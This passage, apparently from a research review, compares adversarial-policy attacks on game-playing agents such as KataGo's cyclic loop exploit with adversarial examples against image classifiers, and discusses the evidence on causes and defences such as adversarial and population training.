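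Czarnecki and colleagues also give a looser version, in which a group of stronger strategies does better as a whole than a group of weaker ones, though individual exceptions are possible. The Go results are compatible with this, because KataGo beats nearly everything that plays at the adversary's level, and the exceptions are a tiny share of all weak strategies. But an attacker needs only one exception. The sampled agents were very unlikely to include one, because none had trained to beat a particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues also mention that people found exploits in OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and suggest that cycles may be harder for learning algorithms than for people.

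### Measuring exploitability from below

In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability can be written as

½ × (w₁ + w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the average winnings of the best possible opponent when it plays first and second. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replaced the best possible opponent, which nobody can compute for Go, with a trained one. It searches ahead with access to the victim's policy, much like the adversaries in the KataGo experiments, and its winnings give a lower bound.

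The bound was fairly tight in games small enough to check. The method found 93% of a learned agent's true exploitability in Leduc poker, a very small poker game, and 97% in Liar's Dice. It was less reliable in a simplified version of no-limit poker. Against a player who acts at random, it found 8.71 of a possible 8.80 units per game, but against a player who always calls, it found only 1.61 of 2.33. Because the method missed nearly a third of the exploitability of such a simple player, its failure to beat a more complicated agent may not show that the agent is hard to exploit.

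Timbers and colleagues also point out that exploitability means little in games like chess. A very strong program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, because the best opponent beats each of them every time. They suggest instead measuring how much training an attacker needs. This measure distinguishes the pass exploit from the cyclic one, which took roughly a hundred times as much computation to find.

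They then attacked AlphaZero-style agents they had trained. In chess, the attacker beat a version saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against those saved after 100,000 or more. They think it failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the attacker found a version of the pass exploit however much the victim searched, but took longer to learn it when the victim searched more. According to Wang and colleagues, a later version of the work reports win rates of 90% against an agent without search and 65% against one with 800 visits.

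The network's mistakes made search less useful. The network gave passing such a low probability that the search did not consider it until the very end of the game, and then the network rated the resulting position as a certain win. In one case, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but passing had already received so many visits that the agent passed anyway.

Timbers and colleagues guess that the victim saw boards like these only at the very start of self-play and later forgot that they lead to a loss. If so, the early data did cover these boards, but they dropped out of the data because the agent improved. Timbers and colleagues compare the exploit to a classifier labeling a noise image as a dog, rather than labeling a picture of a dog as a car. On this view, the pass exploit is more like a classifier's failure on meaningless input far from its training data than like the altered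 panda. They did not test their guess about forgetting by checking the early training games or retraining the agent on such boards.

### Strong agents that are easy to exploit

If gaps in coverage cause adversarial policies, two agents of equal strength could differ greatly in how exploitable they are. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) reports such a case in a card game with hidden hands and decks. The reigning champion, ByteRL, learned by large-scale reinforcement learning and plays without search. Rubin built an agent with a network that imitates top competitors. It searches through possible turns, testing each against a sample of cards the opponent might hold. Rubin then trained an attacker against each agent for 250 rounds and averaged each attacker's last five results.

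| Agent under attack | Win rate against ByteRL | Attacker's final win rate | Attacker's best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | about 50% | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 samples | 50.5% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 samples | 56.6% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

The agent with 16 samples is about as strong as ByteRL, but its attacker won 28 percentage points less often than ByteRL's attacker did. The agent with 64 samples seems to be both stronger and easier to exploit than the one with 16. That comparison is unreliable because the agents had different information about the opponent's deck in the matches against ByteRL, while in the attacks they knew it exactly. Rubin also ran only one attack on each agent. The gap between ByteRL and the searching agents is large enough to take seriously, though part of it may arise because it is hard to train an attacker against a searching opponent.

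Other evidence suggests that self-play reduces exploitability in some games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training attackers against versions saved at different points in its training. The attackers gained about 1.0 per round on average against a version with 10,000 steps of self-play, and less and less against later versions. This fits the theory that self-play approaches an unexploitable strategy, but it would also happen if Solly's remaining faults became too hard for these attackers to find. By contrast, the Go transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained became more vulnerable to the cyclic attack as it got stronger.

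### Training against a population

A common remedy for cycles is to train against a population of different opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on games such as Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides limited resources between several contests. One method keeps all past agents, finds the mixture of them that is hardest to beat, and trains the next agent against that mixture. Another trains each agent mainly against opponents it already beats, so that the population develops specialists. Both methods did much better than self-play, and the second did best.

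Czarnecki and colleagues explain why population size matters. If a population contains every style at a given level, an agent that beats all of its members must belong to a higher level. In their simulations, training with small populations cycled, but in most games it reached the best strategy once the population passed a critical size. Nobody can calculate that size for a game like Go without examining the whole game. The guarantee also depends on including styles that look weak, which is difficult when the population develops from agents that are all trying to win.

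One response is to train some agents only to find faults in the others. DeepMind trained its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, in a "league" that included such "exploiters". League training may still leave gaps, because the exploiters have limited training time and face opponents that keep changing, whereas an outside attacker can study one frozen agent indefinitely.

Self-play covers even less when the players are on the same side. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. Competitive self-play tends to expose faults because a competitor gains by finding an opponent's weakness. A team-mate who exposes a weakness lowers the shared reward, so cooperative agents learn to avoid exposing each other's faults and then fail with an unfamiliar partner. Rewarding an adversary only for harming its partner does not help,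 because the adversary learns to sabotage the task, and no partner can do well against sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary's behaviour to be the best reply to at least one policy that its partner could have played. They report that this produced more robust agents in several cooperative games.

Cooperative agents show that the gaps in self-play training depend on the players' objectives as well as on how much they play. Two pairs of agents could play the same number of games with the same network and still learn about quite different situations, because one pair was rewarded for creating difficulties for each other and the other for avoiding them.

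### Too little data for classifiers

Researchers have also traced the errors of image classifiers to a lack of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple model in which a classifier needs only one example to be accurate but many more to withstand small changes to its inputs.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose every image has 10,000 values. In one class, each value is +1 plus random noise with a typical size of 3, and in the other it is −1 plus the same kind of noise. A linear classifier can use a single example x of the first class as its weights. For a new image of that class, multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives about 10,000, with a random error of about 1,000, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

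Now suppose an attacker can move each value by 0.5. This can lower the total by 0.5 times the sum of the sizes of the weights. Noise in the single example raises the average size of the weights from 1 to about 2.5, so the attacker can subtract about 12,600 and flip the answer. If the weights are instead the average of ten examples, most of the noise cancels. Their average size falls to about 1.14, the attacker can subtract only about 5,700, and the answer stays correct. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, while ordinary accuracy needs only one example.

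Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, linked perturbation attacks to mistakes that classifiers make on randomly corrupted images. Suppose that adding random noise of size σ to each value of an image causes an error with probability μ, and that the border between right and wrong answers is flat near the image. The nearest error is then at a distance of

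σ × z(μ)

where z(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, z is about 2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore only 0.23 away. A typical noisy version of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is about 39 away, or 167 times as far. Ford and colleagues found that real classifiers came close to this prediction. A classifier that handles noisy images well 99% of the time can thus have an error right next to the clean image, with no special flaw to explain it.

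This has the same structure as the one-in-a-million position. A small set of errors hardly matters when inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can choose inputs from that set every time. A classifier's attacker must stay close to a given image, while a game-playing agent's attacker must reach the position by legal moves.

The data also falls short in different ways. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the examples come from the right distribution but there are too few of them, so the classifier's estimates are a little wrong everywhere. A Go engine can generate as many games as its developers can pay for, but nearly all of them come from the same narrow range of play. Ten times as many examples would shrink the classifier's error. If the engine played ten times as many games, a position that comes up once in a million games would come up ten times as often but still make up the same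 tiny share of the data.

### Is training for the average the common root?

The two cases suggest a common explanation: ordinary training minimises average error over the situations in its data, while an attacker picks the worst situation available. Training therefore does little to fix errors that hardly affect the average. For a classifier, these may be errors in directions that natural images rarely vary in, and for an agent, errors in positions that self-play rarely reaches.

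If this explanation is right, errors should be larger where data is scarce, as Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four. Changing the mix of training situations but not the network should also change where the errors occur, as it did for Lim and Soh's robots when the simulated human walked further.

The objection is that the explanation is too broad. Any system tuned for typical use, such as a spam filter or a door lock, will have errors that matter more under attack. Nearly every machine learning system is trained for average performance, so this kind of training cannot explain why some fail badly and others do not.

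There is also direct evidence that a lack of training against an attack is not enough to make it succeed. Stevinson and colleagues trained all their small networks on the same objective, but attacks succeeded only on those that had to squeeze the classes into too few dimensions, so the difference came from how the networks represented their inputs. Opponents that moved at random also mostly did little harm to Gleave and colleagues' robots, although self-play had not trained the robots against them any more than against the adversary.

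Average-case training is therefore better understood as a condition that lets errors survive than as the cause of any particular error. This explanation helps by suggesting where to look for errors and what to change, and adding loop positions to KataGo's training tests that suggestion.

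## What defences reveal about the causes

A defence can test an explanation as well as protect a system. If an agent fails because its training left out some kind of situation, adding that kind of situation should remove the failure, and a new attacker should not be able to bring it back. Researchers have tried this on simulated robots, KataGo and image classifiers. A new attack built against the retrained system is a stronger test than an attack that was part of the training.

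### Retraining the robots

The runner in You Shall Not Pass falls over when an adversarial blocker lies on the ground in front of it. Gleave and colleagues tried the simplest defence, which was to train the runner for longer (fine-tuning). They fine-tuned one copy against only the adversary and another against both the adversary and a normal blocker. The old adversary's win rate then fell from 86% to about 10%.

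Repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat the retrained runner by getting in its way and tripping it. The first adversary had won without touching the runner.

A gap in training coverage would explain this result fairly well. The new adversary was trained with the same method as the old one, so it could have kept confusing the runner from a distance if that had still been the easiest way to win. Instead it learned to obstruct the runner, roughly as a blocker is supposed to. Gleave and colleagues suggest that repeated fine-tuning might protect against a range of adversaries.

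The evidence is weak, though. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on the first tactic that wins, so confusing the retrained runner might still work. Repeating the masking test, in which the runner cannot see its opponent, would show how much of the new adversary's success comes from contact alone.

### Loop positions in KataGo's training

KataGo provides a longer test. In December 2022, David Wu began training it with a small share of self-play games that started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. According to Tseng and colleagues, the share was 0.08% at first. It grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other arrangements of loops, which were also added to the training.

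Adversarial training worked against the original attack. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the Go researchers' website, reports that a network from May 2023 beat the original cyclic adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. The June 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions. But after the researchers trained the adversary further against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. They repeated this process with two later networks.

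| KataGo network | Time spent training on loop positions | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10,000,000 visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

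An attacker who repeated KataGo's entire training run would use 100% of its compute and get an equal opponent, which would win half its games. The last adversary in the table won more than half its games with 9% of that compute, including all the training of the earlier adversaries from which it started. Tseng and colleagues estimate that getting from the adversary that beat the May 2023 network to the one that beat the May 2024 network took only about 290 GPU-days. KataGo's own training between those two networks took about 15,600 GPU-days.

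The results show that more than a year of training KataGo on loops did not eliminate attacks that use loops. The rising win rates do not prove that KataGo became easier to exploit, because each attacker after the first started from an earlier one, and the researchers changed the training schedule between attempts.

Each new adversary used a somewhat different loop. Against the May 2023 network, the loop moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. Against the December 2023 network, the small group inside the loop had a distinctive shape. In February 2024, KataGo began training on positions from the attacks on that network, including both the gift exploit and the new loops. The next adversary beat the May 2024 network with a longer and larger loop.

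The training did make the attack harder for a person to carry out. Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against an earlier version of KataGo. *Positional adversarial training* reports that he failed more than 20 times before he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the loop that its own adversary had used. Much of this gain disappeared when he used the larger loop from the attack on the May 2024 network, with which he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after two failures.

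In Pelrine's win at 512 visits, the network seemed to have learned to recognise part of the danger. Late in the game, he threatened to cut off the tail of KataGo's loop. Connecting the tail would have killed the whole loop, and KataGo did not connect it. It could still have saved the loop on its next turn by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere and lost.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

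One could object that KataGo simply saw too few loops. Tseng and colleagues tested a much larger dose. They started from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. The victim trains until its win rate against the latest adversary stops improving. It plays 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, so that it keeps its general skill.
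2. The adversary trains against the new victim until it wins most games at a chosen level of search, or until it runs out of its allotted compute.

Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The victims rarely reached 100%, though, even against a weak and peculiar strategy. They could also still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, whose games remained in the victims' training data.

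The final victim was still vulnerable when Tseng and colleagues attacked it with the ninth adversary and with two others that had played no part in the nine rounds. One started from an early copy of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build loops, and the other from the finished original.

| Opponent of the final victim | Training compute, as a share of the victim's | Victim's visits | Opponent's win rate |
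|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth adversary | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| New adversary, from the early copy | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| New adversary, from the finished original | 9% | 512 | 91% |

The two new adversaries did much worse against a victim that searched more. The one from the early copy won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help it. The original cyclic adversary, by contrast, had succeeded at low search and then quickly learned to win at high search too. So the nine rounds did help the victim, probably by giving it a better first guess about loops, which search could then correct.

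All nine adversaries from the rounds attacked loops, and so did both new ones, including the one that had not started with that tactic. If the victim had learned a general rule for loops in an early round, later attackers should have had to find another kind of weakness, as the second adversary against the runner apparently did. People find the variants much alike and about equally easy to defend against. In most of them, an amateur could capture the small group inside the loop in time. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the victims learned does not seem to carry over smoothly between variants.

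### Learning cases or learning the rule

Before the results of KataGo's loop training were known, a poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a Go forum thread about the attack, described two possible outcomes. KataGo's weaknesses might be like those of image classifiers, where the poster said training on attacks protects only against the exact noise patterns used. Or they might be missing concepts that a network can learn one at a time until no obvious gaps remain. The poster leaned towards the second because every exploit so far fitted a clear category, such as passing too early or misjudging loops. The poster also thought the network would need only roughly the right idea, because search could fill in the rest.

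In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved because fights around loops vary in so many ways. The groups can have large or small eyes and different numbers of liberties, some of them shared, and three or four groups may be fighting at once.

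Ten such features with two options each would already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of fight. Nine rounds of training would cover very few of them, unless what the agent learned from one kind also applied to the others. Wu has pointed out that an adversary settles on one kind of fight once it finds one that wins, so the particular loop it uses is fairly arbitrary.

Ordinary capturing races in Go vary just as much, and KataGo plays them very well. Wu attributes this to self-play, which explores such races thoroughly. Loops are rare, and what the network learns from ordinary races apparently does not transfer well enough to them. He thinks the lack of data is only part of the cause, because groups that form loops also break rules that work elsewhere.

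His example is the rule for false eyes. An eye is false if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it in, so it does not help the group live. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a loop of stones has two eyes that are both false by this rule, but the group lives because the stones around each eye stay connected the other way round the loop. People often find this confusing at first but usually understand it after a short explanation.

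Applying the false-eye rule to a loop makes it look weaker than it is, while counting its liberties twice makes it look stronger. Errors in both directions also come up in the forum post's thread. This makes double counting less likely to be the whole explanation, and suggests that KataGo applies several ordinary rules where they do not hold.

The results of adding data therefore refute only the simplest version of the coverage explanation, that a modest sample of the missing situations would be enough. The network may need to see thousands of kinds of loop because it treats each one nearly separately, whereas a person who understands why the loop matters needs only a few. This difference might disappear with unlimited data, but for an engine with a fixed training budget it determines whether the weakness remains.

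### Changing the network while keeping the data

If the difficulty lies partly in learning the rule, a network better suited to long-distance patterns should do better with the same data. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* with ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They trained a ten-block ResTNet and a ten-block purely convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players.

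They then set up 24 positions containing loops, taken from the original adversary's games against KataGo, and had each network play 720 games against that adversary. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against ResTNet. ResTNet also predicted more accurately which player would own the stones in the loop.

ResTNet improved on ladders as well. Ju and colleagues froze ResTNet and the convolutional network, then trained a small extra output on each to predict whether a ladder would succeed, so the predictions had to rely on what each network already represented. They were correct 59.2% of the time for the convolutional network and 80.0% for ResTNet. Ladders are not rare in human games, so this improvement is hard to explain by coverage alone.

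Self-play is probably not necessary for the weakness, although Ju and colleagues do not draw this conclusion from their experiment. Neither network had trained by self-play, yet the convolutional one lost most of its games from the loop positions. AlphaZero-style training, which uses self-play, was one of the two candidate causes that Tseng and colleagues had left. The evidence is not conclusive, because these small networks play far below KataGo's level and might have lost some of the games anyway. But the conclusion fits Wu's estimate that dangerous loops are also very rare in games between strong human players.

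Ju and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against ResTNet, so the drop in attack success from 70% to 24% could disappear if someone did. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also resisted the original adversary well until that adversary trained against it.

### KataGo's networks since 2024

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. There appears to be no published attack on a later one, so it is unclear how well the current networks resist loops. They have changed a good deal since then. According to its training website, the KataGo project released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models.

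The KataGo project's strength ratings cannot show whether a network has become better at handling cyclic attacks. The ratings come from matches between KataGo networks, which do not try to build loops against each other, so a network's rating could rise a great deal without any change in how it handles these attacks.

The earlier experiments give mixed evidence. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the weakness, but it trained without loop positions. ResTNet's results suggest that a network with some transformer blocks makes better use of the same examples. If the new KataGo networks still train on loops, they will be the first strong engines to combine the two defences. Testing them would require a new adversary, because the old ones had already lost most of their effectiveness against convolutional networks trained on loops.

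### What adversarial training does for classifiers

The forum post was too pessimistic about classifiers. Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average loss over its training images. Adversarial training instead minimises

average over images of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(x + d, y) ]

For each image, an attack searches for the allowed change d that most increases the current network's loss, and the network then learns from the altered image with its correct label. The attack is recomputed each time, so the network cannot succeed just by memorising particular noise patterns.

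Adversarial training gives classifiers partial protection against attacks they were not trained on. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier labelled about six in ten attacked images correctly, while the final victim agent in Tseng and colleagues' experiment lost most of its games against new loop attacks when it used little search.

One reason may be the compute needed to find an attack. Attacking a classifier takes only a few steps along the gradient, so a network that goes through 50,000 training images a hundred times can be trained on five million new attacks. The Go victim was trained against nine adversaries in all, and training them took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. Perhaps a Go engine trained against thousands of adversaries would do as well as the classifier. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute,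 and they think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect an engine.

The other reason is that the classifier has something simpler to learn. Every attack on it moves the input by at most ε, so it can resist many attacks at once by responding less to small changes anywhere in the image. A Go engine can't defend against loops this way, because a single stone often does change the correct answer. It has to work out which stones matter in each new arrangement. If this is right, adversarial training helps classifiers more than Go engines partly because input sensitivity is a large part of the classifiers' problem and a smaller part of the Go engines'.

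Both defences fail in a similar way when the attacker makes a kind of change they weren't prepared for. The hardened MNIST classifier failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, though a person would still read the same digit. Similarly, a person would see a loop in the middle of one side as the same problem as a loop in the corner. Each system learned roughly the attacks it saw in training, not the broader category a person would use.

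### Accuracy against robustness

One account of classifier fragility does not apply to Go. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) argues that a classifier may have to give up some accuracy to become robust, and uses a simplified example to show how this can happen.

Suppose a classifier has to tell class A from class B using one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is +1 or −1 and points to the correct class 95% of the time. Each weak clue averages +0.03 for class A and −0.03 for class B, plus random noise with a typical size of 1. The average of the weak clues has a typical error of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every value by 0.06 can turn each +0.03 into −0.03, which makes the same classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is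 right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

Combining the clues in a different way does not solve the problem. After the attack, most images of class A have weak clues that point to B and a strong clue that points to A. These images look exactly like the rare images of class B whose strong clue is misleading, so a classifier that gets those rare images right must get the attacked ones wrong. The weak clues correspond to Ilyas and colleagues' fragile features.

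Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental trade-off of this kind. Under the rules, every position has one correct result, regardless of who set it up or why. An engine that evaluated every position correctly would be both the strongest possible player and impossible to exploit. KataGo's errors about loops therefore cannot come from a conflict between playing well in ordinary games and playing well under attack.

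In practice, a defence can still weaken an agent. The final victim of the nine rounds lost 66% of its games to the June 2022 KataGo, the network it had started from, when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had expected some loss of strength and were willing to accept more than KataGo's developer would. The victim may have had too little capacity to learn loops without forgetting other things, or may have spent too many games on a peculiar opponent. More training or a larger network could fix either problem, but would not help the classifier in the example.

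The conflict between accuracy and robustness may matter less for real images than the example suggests. People recognise photographs accurately, and small changes to the pixels are thought to have little effect on their judgement, although Tseng and colleagues note that researchers are still studying this. If people are both accurate and robust, the images must contain the information needed to be both.

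### Crossing the two defences

The most direct test of a common cause would be to harden a policy against small changes to its observations and then train an adversarial opponent against it. If input sensitivity lets the opponent win, the hardened policy should be much harder to beat. The reverse test would be to look for small perturbations that fool a policy trained against adversarial opponents. Gleave and colleagues, who studied robots, and Tseng and colleagues, who studied Go, ran neither test. Both groups tested their retrained agents against new opponents that play by the rules, but not against edited inputs.

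The closest evidence concerns natural changes to the screen image, such as altered brightness or blurring. Korkmaz reported in 2023 that policies trained with the best adversarial training methods of the time handled these changes worse than ordinary policies did. If a defence against crafted noise does not carry over even to other changes to the same image, it probably would not do much against an opponent that leads the agent into unfamiliar situations. This prediction could be wrong, because an opponent might depend on sensitivities that blurring does not affect.

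*PATROL*, also from 2023, defends against adversarial policies without using noise. It trains an agent towards a Nash equilibrium and proves a lower bound on the agent's performance against any opponent. It also argues that most defences designed for classifiers do not transfer directly to this setting, because the attacker's powers are different. This is plausible, but a difference in the attacker's powers does not show whether the same fault in the network causes both kinds of failure.

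Any cross-test would also need a new attack on each hardened policy. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained agents with six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of one learned method for altering observations, varying only the settings. The settings that did the most damage to one defence overlapped very little with those that did the most damage to another. An attack tuned on an ordinary policy could therefore fail against a hardened one and give the misleading impression that the defence had carried over.

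KataGo would be convenient for this test because it has already faced both kinds of attack. One could run Lan and colleagues' attack, which adds one or two meaningless stones to ordinary positions, on both the final victim of the nine rounds and the June 2022 network it started from. A retrained agent often may resist an attack only because it has become a better player, but the final victim is weaker than the original network in normal games. If it were still harder to fool with added stones, training against loops would have fixed a weakness that both attacks exploit.

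Latent adversarial training, which Tseng and colleagues suggest as a way to find many attacks with less computation, would test the connection between game exploits and perturbation attacks. It perturbs the network's internal values during training instead of its input, so no one has to construct a position that produces those values. A small change to the values that represent a group's safety might have the same effect as thousands of different loops. If this training made an engine resist new cyclic adversaries, a method based on small perturbations would have corrected an error that perturbations of the board do not explain.
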